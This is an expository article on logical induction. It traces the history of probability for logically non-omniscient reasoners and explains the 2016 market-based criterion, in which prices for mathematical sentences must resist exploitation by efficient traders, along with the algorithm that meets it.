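# Logical induction: how a market of traders can hold contradictory beliefs on any day and still converge

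## Probability for reasoners who have not finished thinking, 1950 to early 2016

Logical induction is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities as a computer works through more proofs. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. They treated each probability as a price in a simulated market and required that no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited money at bounded risk. A reasoner that meets this requirement is called a *logical inductor*, or a Garrabrant inductor, after the paper's first author, Scott Garrabrant.

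The question behind logical induction, what a reasoner should believe about a mathematical fact before working it out, is much older than 2016. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan points out that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th decimal digit of π a probability of about 1/10, and that this is odd because the digit isn't random. Anyone who knows the definition of π already has all the information that determines the digit, and lacks only the computing time.

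*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a thought experiment to distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty. An onlooker knows which program a computer is running but may still be unsure of its output. If the input came from a coin toss the onlooker did not see, the onlooker has *empirical* uncertainty, which is about how the world is and cannot be removed by thinking alone. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the onlooker has not done the calculation, the onlooker has *logical* uncertainty, which is about what follows from things one already knows and can be removed by thinking. Bayes' theorem gives a good account of how to learn from seeing the coin, but not of how to learn about the digit by calculating.

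### Why the laws of probability leave no room for a 10% digit

The trouble comes from the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, arithmetic can prove it by calculation. Arithmetic can then also prove "if 1+1=2, then φ", since an if-then sentence holds whenever its second half holds. So a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must therefore give φ a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so 10% violates the law. The laws of probability thus require reasoners to already believe every consequence of what they believe, a demand philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

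Some vocabulary makes the point exact. A *theory* is a set of axioms that a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the axioms. A sentence with a proof is a theorem, and a sentence whose negation has a proof is refutable. Some sentences are neither. PA cannot settle whether PA itself is consistent, for instance, and logicians call a sentence of this sort *independent* of the theory. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is *coherent*, relative to a theory, if

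- every theorem gets probability 1,
- every refutable sentence gets probability 0,
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.

The familiar laws follow from these, including that a sentence is never more probable than one it implies, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete and consistent ways to fill in the truth values that the theory leaves open. A coherent assignment can therefore be uncertain about independent sentences, because different completions disagree about them, but not about the digits of π. PA can prove the output of any program that halts by writing out the steps of the run, so every completion has the same 10^100th digit. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) accordingly interpret a coherent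 assignment as the final state of a reasoner who has thought forever.

The best-known reason not to give up the laws of probability lightly, even for finite reasoners, is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). A *share* of φ is a contract that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the argument treats a reasoner's probability for φ as the price at which the reasoner will either buy or sell a share. If the reasoner prices each of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on at 12 cents, a bookie can sell the reasoner one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one share pays out, so the bookie hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents, whatever the digit is. If the price is 8 cents a share, the bookie can instead buy all ten for 80 cents and collect $1. The reasoner avoids both losses only if the ten prices add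 up to $1. In general, a reasoner can avoid every such sure loss only by having coherent prices, and many people have taken this as the main reason for thinking that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability.

### Good, Savage, Hacking and Eells

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the conflict with logical omniscience by 1950. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he also proposed a weaker form of coherence that limited reasoners could meet, and wanted any method for refining beliefs about logic to be one that a machine could carry out. The statistician Leonard Savage returned to the problem in 1967. He asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. He also asked that, where a reasoner knows nothing more specific, the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims turn out true, as in the π example.

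In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a natural repair, which was to let the reasoner ignore the law about implication until the reasoner has proved that A implies B, and to weaken the Dutch book argument to match. The reasoner can then assign 10% to a digit. But until the proof is found, the rule permits any other probability too, including 99% for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods unsatisfactory in the end, though close in spirit to their own.

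In 1990 the philosopher Ellery Eells explained why the original Dutch book argument requires too much of reasoners. If the ten shares in the earlier example are correctly priced at 10 cents each, the earlier bookie can no longer win, but a bookie who has computed the digit can buy the winning share for 10 cents and collect a dollar. By de Finetti's standard this is a Dutch book, because the profit is logically certain. A bookie can therefore beat a reasoner by knowing one theorem that the reasoner does not, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Hacking and Eells both hoped for a weaker kind of safety from bookies that would still force good reasoning. Finding the right kind turned out to be most of the problem, and neither of them found it.

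The philosopher of science Clark Glymour raised a related problem in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and they counted the drift as strong evidence for general relativity when Einstein's theory explained it. Glymour pointed out that a perfect Bayesian cannot do this, because the drift already had probability 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. Physicists had learned a logical fact, that the new theory implies the old observation. The philosopher David Corfield gives a numerical example in a comment under Yuan's post. Someone derives a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend then mentions that with the height set to zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If there was a further 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass this test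 anyway, the test had a 60% chance of success, and confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. This reasoning is sensible, but a coherent reasoner could never perform it, because the statement that the formula passes is either provable or refutable and so had probability 1 or 0 from the start.

### Ideal beliefs and programs that approach them

Researchers in the early 2010s mostly took another route. Even if no limited reasoner can be coherent, they could describe an ideal set of coherent beliefs and look for a program whose successive guesses approach it.

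Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns probabilities to logical sentences by building theories at random. A random process writes down sentences one after another, with shorter sentences more likely, and throws away any sentence that contradicts those already on the list. The list is infinite, and with probability 1 it settles every sentence one way or the other. The probability of φ is the chance that φ appears on the list. Demski proved that these probabilities are coherent. No program can run the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list is consistent, but a program can approximate it. The program generates a list, spends a time t searching for contradictions, drops a sentence whenever it finds a contradiction, and stops when either φ or its negation appears. Then it raises t and starts again. The fraction of runs that end in φ converges to the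 probability of φ.

A computer could now approximate a coherent set of beliefs about all of mathematics. This was an achievement, but convergence puts almost no constraint on the guesses along the way. A program could give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge. For a claim about a long computation, the program may therefore give no sensible probability until the computation has finished, when an estimate is no longer useful.

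The other weakness concerns the ideal beliefs themselves. Paul Christiano raised it, and Jeremy Hahn wrote it up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Suppose there are 10^100 claims with no logical connection to one another, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of them are true. Each should then get a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead marks each claim it reaches true or false with roughly equal probability. After about 2 × 10^99 claims, it has marked 10% of the total false and must mark all the rest true. If it reached the claims in a random order, each would still get a probability of about 0.9. But it tends to reach claims with short descriptions first, and these keep a probability near 0.5. The prior therefore treats simple claims as especially likely to be exceptions to the trend, without any reason to do so.

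Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, a paper that came out in a journal the following year, wanted beliefs that can learn general laws from examples. Suppose someone has checked the first n cases of "every x has property ψ". The law implies each of its cases, so its probability given the evidence is

P(every x has ψ) / P(the first n cases have ψ).

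This climbs to 1 exactly when the law starts with a probability above 0 and the denominator shrinks toward the numerator. Hutter and colleagues call the requirement on the denominator the *Gaifman condition*. It says that the probability of a universal sentence equals the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite lists of its cases. They name the requirement on the starting probability after Antoine Cournot. It says roughly that any sentence that could hold in a world where everything has a name gets a probability above 0. They proved that probabilities meeting both conditions exist, and that these and only these can confirm every universal hypothesis that could hold in such a world. This is a very attractive picture of ideal learning, but it still describes a logically omniscient reasoner, and for arithmetic no program can even approach it.

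PA proves or refutes every quantifier-free claim about particular numbers, so coherence gives each of these a probability of 1 or 0. Under the Gaifman condition, "Every x has ψ" then gets 1 if every case has 1, and 0 otherwise. Repeating this step gives a 1 or a 0 to sentences with any number of layers of "every" and "some". The sentences that get 1 are exactly the truths of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that set. But a formula of arithmetic can define anything that a program approaches in the limit, so no program can approach these probabilities in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give a proof along these lines for languages that add scientific vocabulary to arithmetic. They note that Gaifman and Marc Snir had in effect stated the result in 1982 without proving it.

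### What Sawin and Demski ruled out

Perhaps the Gaifman condition was too greedy, and one should ask for it only where it seems hardest to refuse. The simplest universal sentences are the Π1 sentences, of the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a program can check each case. "This program never halts" is one. It sounds reasonable that belief in a true Π1 sentence should approach certainty as the confirmed cases pile up. Will Sawin and Demski showed in July 2013 that this is already too much. MIRI's *New report* (2014), the announcement that finally released their paper, summarises the price: given some plausible coherence properties, beliefs of this kind must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. (A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", as in "this program halts on every input".)

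Garrabrant and colleagues later restated the result as a clash among four desiderata, which no single method can satisfy together:

- *Computable approximability*: a program produces the successive probabilities.
- *Non-dogmatism*: no sentence gets stuck at 0 or 1 without a refutation or a proof.
- *Gaifman inductivity*: belief in a true Π1 sentence approaches certainty as the reasoner sees more of its cases.
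- *A very weak form of coherence in the limit*.

(With full coherence in the limit, there is a clash even without non-dogmatism.)

A self-referential sentence shows where the conflict comes from. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the program's successive probabilities, and suppose they converge. Since arithmetic can describe any program, there is a Π2 sentence σ that amounts to "for every k, Pₙ(σ) is below 1/k for infinitely many n". Suppose the limiting probability of σ were above 0. Then σ would be false, and for some n and k, "from stage n on, the probability of σ never drops below 1/k" would be a true Π1 sentence. By Gaifman inductivity, the probability of that Π1 sentence goes to 1. But the sentence implies that σ is false, so even weak coherence sends the probability of σ to 0, which contradicts the supposition. The limit must therefore be 0, which makes σ true. The program is dogmatic, because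 it assigns limiting probability 0 to a true sentence that no sound theory could refute.

Anyone who wants an algorithm has to give something up here. The 2016 proposal gives up Gaifman inductivity and keeps the other three.

Christiano's 2014 report on non-omniscient reasoning starts from the limited reasoner. Hahn's workshop note describes a setting of this kind, in which a mathematician with finite memory holds only certain sentences in mind and must respect an equivalence only if its proof can be written using those sentences. Anything whose proof needs other sentences can stay uncertain. Among the probability assignments that meet these constraints, Christiano suggested choosing one that maximises a quantity like entropy, so that the mathematician commits to no more than the constraints require. This gives a limited reasoner a definite state of belief at a definite time, which Demski's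 ideal does not. Otherwise it resembles Hacking's repair, because the constraints apply once the proof is within the reasoner's reach. There is still no good theory of suspected but unproven connections, which are most of what mathematicians have hunches about.

### The Benford test and inductive coherence

The eventual solution drew on an idea from machine learning. In 2012 Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a prediction market as a learning algorithm, in which bettors trade on events and the market's prices serve as the learner's probabilities. Their market covered only ordinary events. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own results as extending the idea to a market that prices every sentence of a formal language, including sentences that imply or contradict one another and sentences about the market itself.

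Before developing logical induction, Garrabrant and various co-authors worked directly on the problem of the far digit. Earlier researchers had fixed a sentence and studied where its probability goes as thinking time grows. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) instead gave the program a limited time for each sentence and studied how its probabilities behave along an endless series of harder and harder sentences.

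Their example uses numbers that grow extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. All are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀2 of them, about 30.1%, start with 1. Nobody is likely ever to learn the first digit of the third number. If a reasoner must quickly give a probability that it is a 1, the only reasonable answer seems to be 30.1%. A program passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" converge to log₁₀2.

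A programmer could of course just type the figure in, so the real target was a general version of the test. It covers any easily recognised series of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like the tosses of a biased coin. To say what "look like" means, they considered every quick program W that picks out some of the sentences. If p is the coin's bias and r is the fraction of theorems among the first m sentences that W picks, then they required

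|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. Tosses of a real coin would stay within this bound with probability 1, for a large enough c. So the condition says that no short, fast program can find a part of the series where the odds are noticeably different. The algorithm that passes the test works by looking for a reference class. Given a sentence, it searches for a simple class that contains the sentence, checks whether some subclass has a different frequency, and settles on the probability that holds up best.

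This gets the 10% digit right, provided no fast method can predict the digits better. It lacks almost everything Demski's approach had. If a theorem is prefixed with ever longer strings of double negations, the probabilities of the resulting sentences do converge to 1. For an independent sentence, it is unclear whether the probabilities converge at all. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the paper, states that the approach's main drawback is that it is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit.

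*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows why learning from such data is hard even without the logic. A learner predicts large computations after seeing the results of small ones, and the wait for feedback keeps growing. Trusting whichever forecaster has the lowest total error so far can fail in this setting. Suppose the forecasters must predict a fair coin once, the next coin ten times and the next a hundred times, each time before seeing any result for that coin. An honest forecaster says 50% and loses 1/4 of a point per prediction, while a gambler always predicts heads with certainty. The newest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions to date, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average loss is at most about a tenth of a point per prediction and the gambler looks like the better forecaster. The paper's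 algorithm avoids this problem by comparing two forecasters only on predictions that each come after feedback on the one before. It converges to the best possible predictions wherever some forecaster in its pool already makes them, but there is no guarantee if the best available forecaster is merely good.

*Inductive coherence*, from April 2016, took up the other half of the problem, the logical relations between sentences. If f is a slow program, the claims f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 1 can't both be true, and a good reasoner should see this and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1 long before running f. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a requirement on a program's successive probabilities Mₙ. Suppose a program can write down three series of sentences, φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ, in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n), and the theory proves for each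 n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. Then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) must converge to 1. The definition also requires that the probability of a contradiction goes to 0, and that probabilities converge along any polynomial-time series in which each sentence implies the next.

If two of the three sentences are contradictions, the requirement implies that along any quickly written series of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem at stage n converges to 1, even if the shortest proofs grow too fast for anyone to have found them by then. Likewise, in a quickly written series of pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between the nth pair's probabilities at stage n converges to 0. Each single sentence also has a limiting probability, and the limits are jointly coherent. The algorithm that achieves this is a variant of Demski's that samples random programs instead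 of random sentences and treats whatever a program prints as a list of claims. One short program can print infinitely many theorems, so a single sample can add a whole pattern to the random theory. The running time may be exponential or worse.

But inductive coherence only covers patterns in what the theory can prove. The paper ends with the question of whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, and nothing in its definition gives a reason to expect a probability of 10%. In mid-2016, one algorithm got the frequencies right and another got much of the logic right, but each ignored what the other handled. The second algorithm's inventors wrote that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two frameworks. The 2015 paper had already raised the question of whether any machine could pass the general Benford test and also converge to coherent beliefs. People wanted a program that assigns good probabilities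 while the proofs are still out of reach and eventually becomes coherent. The answer that came in September returned to the bookie, but required safety only from bookies with limited time to compute.

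## The 2016 proposal: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues state their condition on good reasoning in terms of a market in shares of mathematical sentences. As in the Dutch book argument, a share of φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for φ. Traders deal only with the reasoner, who acts as the *market maker*. The reasoner posts a price for every share and must buy or sell as many shares at that price as the traders order.

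### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A *price list* assigns every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. Each price must be a fraction that a program can compute. A *market* is an endless sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., one for each day, and a single program produces every list. Pₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n. In the markets that the paper constructs, only finitely many prices are nonzero on any given day. A market is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, and the reasoner fills in one column a day.

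The spreadsheet separates what a reasoner believes from what the reasoner could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count a long row of ones to know whether its sum is even. In this framework, a belief counts only once the reasoner has written it into the day's column.

The reasoner learns which sentences have been proved from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a finite number of sentences each day and never retracts one. Dₙ is the list of all sentences released by day n. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The reasoner must set good prices for sentences long before the process releases them.

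To measure how well traders are doing, the paper uses *worlds* to value shares in sentences that are still open. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when φ and ψ are both true.

Plausibility requires nothing more, so many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 can remain plausible until the deductive process releases a sentence that rules it out, though no plausible world makes the digit both a 7 and not a 7. The standard is this low so that a computer can apply it. Checking whether a world agrees with all of arithmetic would require knowing every consequence of the axioms, but a computer can check finitely many sentences against Dₙ with a truth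 table. As Dₙ grows, fewer worlds remain plausible. The process is *complete* for a theory Γ if the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with Γ.

A day's release therefore reveals very little about what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this by replacing sentences with numbers. The reasoner learns, for example, that #92305 or #19666 is true, that #50105 and #68386 are both true, and that #8517 is false. A good reasoner has to learn arithmetic from lists like this.

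### How a trader places its orders

Each day a trader submits a *trading strategy*, a set of formulas that turn prices into orders. With the formula max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)), for example, the trader buys shares only if φ cost more on day 6 than ψ did on day 7, and the number of shares equals the price difference in dollars. If φ cost 50 cents and ψ cost 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 of a share. Other formulas can give negative numbers, which are orders to sell, and traders may sell shares they do not own.

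A formula can use fractions and any prices up to and including the current day's. It can add, multiply, take the larger of two quantities, and divide by a quantity, replacing the divisor with 1 if it is less than 1. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price never makes an order jump. This matters because the prices will also depend on the orders.

A strategy for day n that deals in k sentences has the form

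T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

For each sentence φᵢ on its list, the trader buys ξᵢ shares at the day's price. The formula ξᵢ gives the size of the order, and φᵢ inside the bracket stands for a share, which counts as $1 or $0 depending on the world.

Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the trade is worth −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. The trader gains $2.40 in a world where only φ is true and loses $2.60 in a world where only ψ is true. At the day's prices for φ and ψ, the total is zero. This holds for every trade, so each trade is fair when it is made, according to the reasoner's own beliefs. A trader can profit only where the truth, or a later price, differs from the price at which it traded.

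The paper's example of a complete strategy compares φ with "not not φ". Write a for the day's price of φ and b for that of "not not φ". The strategy is

T = (b − a)·(φ − a) + (a − b)·(not-not-φ − b).

If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the trader buys 0.2 of a share of φ for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of a share of "not not φ" for 12 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader's payout on φ always equals what it owes on "not not φ", and it keeps the 4 cents. If the prices are reversed, it buys "not not φ" and sells φ. With prices a and b, the profit is always (b − a)², so this trader never makes a loss.

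A *trader* is an endless sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if some program can write the nth strategy in time polynomial in n. A trader whose limit is n² steps, for instance, gets a million steps on day 1,000. The limit applies only to writing the formulas. The prices are filled in afterwards, so a trader can react to prices it could not have computed within that limit.

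### What counts as exploiting the market

Take all of a trader's trades up to day n, cash included, and work out what they are worth in each world that is plausible on that day. Do the same for every day and collect the results in one set:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }.

W(…) is the trader's net worth if each share is worth $1 when its sentence is true in W and $0 otherwise. The set therefore contains every net worth the trader could plausibly have had on any day. The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's plausible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its plausible gains have no limit.

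The simplest case in the paper is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share of it every day. Suppose the deductive process first releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares that are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead by day 1,000, so it has exploited the market while risking only $4.50.

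In this case one can imagine the reasoner paying out $1 on each share once the proof arrives. The paper's next example shows why the definition doesn't rely on payouts. Let φ and ψ be sentences independent of PA, where PA can still prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first there are plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost its $5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", those worlds are no longer plausible. In the remaining worlds the shares are worth $10 or $20 in total, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

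No proof will ever settle either share, so in an ordinary prediction market the trader could never collect its money. The 2016 proposal still counts the gain in full. If the prices stay where they are and the trader repeats the purchase every day, it exploits the market. A reasoner that leaves its prices badly matched can therefore be exploited even on sentences that nobody can decide.

The trader in φ and "not not φ" shows why one has to consider all traders at once. If the gap between the two prices stays at 20 cents, this trader makes 4 cents a day and exploits the market. If the gap instead shrinks, to 1/n dollars on day n, the daily profits in dollars are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to less than $1.65 however long it trades. But a second trader that multiplies each day's order by n² makes a dollar every day, and the larger orders carry no extra risk because the shares cancel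 out. So this market is also exploitable, though not by the first trader.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor* over that process, or over Γ if the process is complete for Γ.

### Why unlimited gains, bounded risk and polynomial time

The market lets traders win some money because only a logically omniscient reasoner could prevent it. For any theorem, however deep, there is a trader whose program contains that theorem and buys one share of it on day 1. Writing the order takes no time, and the trader, like Eells's bookie, profits if the price is below $1. But that profit can't exceed $1. To exploit a market, a trader needs an endless supply of wrongly priced shares, either because the same mistake persists or because new mistakes follow a pattern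 that a quick program can find.

The reasoner may therefore make any finite number of mistakes, of any size. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would remain one even if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because no trader can make more than a finite sum in one day. The drawback is that no finite record of prices, however bad, can show that a market fails the criterion, which restricts only the whole infinite sequence.

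The bound on risk excludes gamblers. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It makes $2 on the first batch, $20 on the second and $200 on the third. But while it holds the second batch, it is $38 down in any world where the sentence is false, and while it holds the third, it is $378 down. Both its profits and its possible losses are unlimited, so it does not exploit the market. A more careful trader that never holds more than one share does exploit the market, because it makes 20 cents on each swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk.

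Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for convenience, because polynomial-time programs remain polynomial when combined in the usual ways. They note that limiting traders to n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Some limit is necessary, because a trader with enough time to run the market's own program could work out each day's prices in advance and bet on sentences about those prices. Over a theory like PA, such a trader could exploit any market that a program can produce. The market therefore needs more computing time than the traders it must withstand.

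The limit also allows uncertainty. A trader can have any particular digit of π built into its program, so it can know any single digit. But if the digits in a series are so far out that finding the nth one takes 2ⁿ steps, a polynomial-time trader falls further and further behind, and unless there is a shortcut it can't know the nth digit on day n. A reasoner who prices each possible value at 10 cents is wrong about all these digits by de Finetti's standard, but need not lose an unlimited amount to any efficient trader.

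In a shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) present the criterion as a Dutch book test in which the bookies are programs. De Finetti's test counts even bets that nobody could find, whereas a market fails the new test only if one fixed, fast program can keep winning without limit. Hacking and Eells had hoped for this sort of weakening.

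In one respect, though, the new test is stricter. A Dutch book must guarantee a profit, whereas exploitation requires only that the *possible* gain be unlimited. Suppose a trader spends less than a dollar in total on shares in one sentence, and the number of shares it holds grows without limit. The trader exploits the market even if the sentence is never proved, as long as the deductive process never refutes it, because on every day there is a plausible world in which all the shares pay out.

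The threat of losing money is a weaker reason to obey the criterion than it was in the original Dutch book argument, because anyone who bets for only a finite number of days can lose any sum and still be following a logical inductor. The better reason is that the criterion implies other desirable properties. The 2017 paper lists twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner, including calibration, coherence in the limit and trust in one's own future beliefs. The method was designed to satisfy only two of them: a program can carry it out, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Versions of the other ten provably follow.

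### Traders compared with forecasters

A standard technique in machine learning, the *ensemble method*, combines predictions from a pool of experts and gives more weight to those with better records. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s is the idealised version. Its experts are all the computable hypotheses about a stream of data. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and Bayes' theorem adjusts the weights as the data come in. Each hypothesis has to predict the whole stream.

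A trader doesn't have to submit forecasts. It can look at the combined prices and bet against a single mistake in them. Suppose φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 45. A trader can buy one share of each for 75 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every plausible world. It can do this without any information about whether φ is true or what φ means, and without a forecast for any other sentence. In an ordinary ensemble, an expert whose only information was that the two probabilities should add up to 100% couldn't submit a forecast, because that information doesn't determine either probability.

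Knowledge can thus enter the market in very small pieces. For a slow program f that returns only 0, 1 or 2, one trader might enforce the rule that the prices of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) = 2" add up to a dollar. Another might have found that f(n) is more often 2 when some fast program returns 17. Neither could forecast f(n) alone, but together their trades push the three prices toward values that fit both patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that this is one of the main reasons the approach succeeds. Combining knowledge this way also makes individual prices harder to explain. In the 2017 paper, they concede that the way a logical inductor revises a particular belief is not very transparent, and that there may be a more principled account of it.

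### The existence theorem

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that this demanding criterion can always be met, unlike the combination of properties that Sawin and Demski ruled out in 2013. For every deductive process, there is a computable market that meets the logical induction criterion relative to that process, so every theory whose axioms a program can list has a computable logical inductor. The paper proves this with an algorithm, LIA, that prices shares so that a weighted combination of all efficient traders can gain almost nothing each day.

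The theorem assumes very little about the deductive process. The same algorithm learns about arithmetic when connected to a program that lists theorems of PA, and about sets when connected to a prover for set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some sentences could even describe the pixels of a webcam image, so that a single market would learn from both observation and proof. The process could also release a contradiction, but the criterion is informative only for consistent theories. After a contradiction, no world would be plausible, so no trader could add to its plausible gains and every market would pass the test.

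The theorem also doesn't limit how long the program takes to compute each day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. They compare it with Solomonoff's method, which no computer can run but which has still guided the design of practical algorithms.

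## How the algorithm sets prices and how money passes between traders

LIA, the algorithm behind the existence theorem, calculates each day's prices with three subroutines. *Budgeter* cuts back the orders of any trader that could lose more than a set sum. *TradingFirm* combines the budgeted orders of many traders into one. *MarketMaker* searches for prices at which that combined order can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

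### Prices that leave nothing to gain

Such a price is easy to find with one sentence and two traders. Suppose the price of φ is p dollars, trader A orders 2(0.7 − p) shares, and trader B orders 0.4 − p shares. A buys below 70 cents and sells above it, B does the same around 40 cents, and A reacts twice as strongly as B. Together they order 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.6. At 60 cents, A buys 0.2 of a share for 12 cents and B sells the same amount. If φ is provable, A's holding is worth 20 cents and B owes 20 cents, so a net 8 cents passes from B to A. If φ is refutable, the shares are worthless and 12 cents have passed from A to B.

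The money passes through the market maker, whose purchases and sales cancel out at 60 cents. At any other price, the market maker would be a net buyer or seller. At 50 cents it would have to sell a net 0.3 of a share, and would lose 15 cents if φ were true. At 70 cents it would have to buy a net 0.3 of a share, and would lose 21 cents if φ were false.

Some orders don't balance at any price. If both traders want to buy one share of φ at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1 and sells them one share each. It can't lose money on these sales, because a share is never worth more than $1. If both want to sell at every price, MarketMaker buys their shares at $0, where it can't lose money either.

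The 2005 paper *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, gives this rule for a single event. A gambler orders S(p) shares when the forecast is p, where S is continuous. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p. If S is positive everywhere, the forecast is 1, and if S is negative everywhere, it is 0. These cases cover every possibility, because a continuous S that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. The gambler's capital changes by S(p)·(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and under this rule the change is never positive.

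The forecaster here makes no attempt to predict anything, and good forecasts come out only if the gambler is good at finding faults. In their experiment, Vovk and colleagues used a gambler who looks for bad calibration. At price p, it orders

S(p) = K(p, p₁)·(y₁ − p₁) + K(p, p₂)·(y₂ − p₂) + …,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the past forecasts, y₁, y₂ and so on are the outcomes, and K is a weight that is large when a past forecast was close to p. The gambler therefore buys if events with forecasts near p have happened more often than forecast. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, the forecasts that left this gambler nothing to gain were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly repeats the frequency so far. When 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones followed the coin tosses, the forecasts moved down fairly quickly and later climbed back up, with a pause around 50%.

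### Why an order may not jump

The rule fails if an order can switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence χ that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A share of χ therefore pays $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise would make at least 50 cents a day, whatever price the market maker set.

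This is why the formulas in a trading strategy have to be continuous. A trader can approximate the forbidden strategy with a ramp. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, buy less as the price rises to 50 cents, and then sell more as the price rises further, reaching one share at 51 cents. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, so MarketMaker has a safe price. The trader can make its ramp steeper every day, but there is always some small range of prices over which its order hardly changes. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement to mean that traders see prices only to a finite precision.

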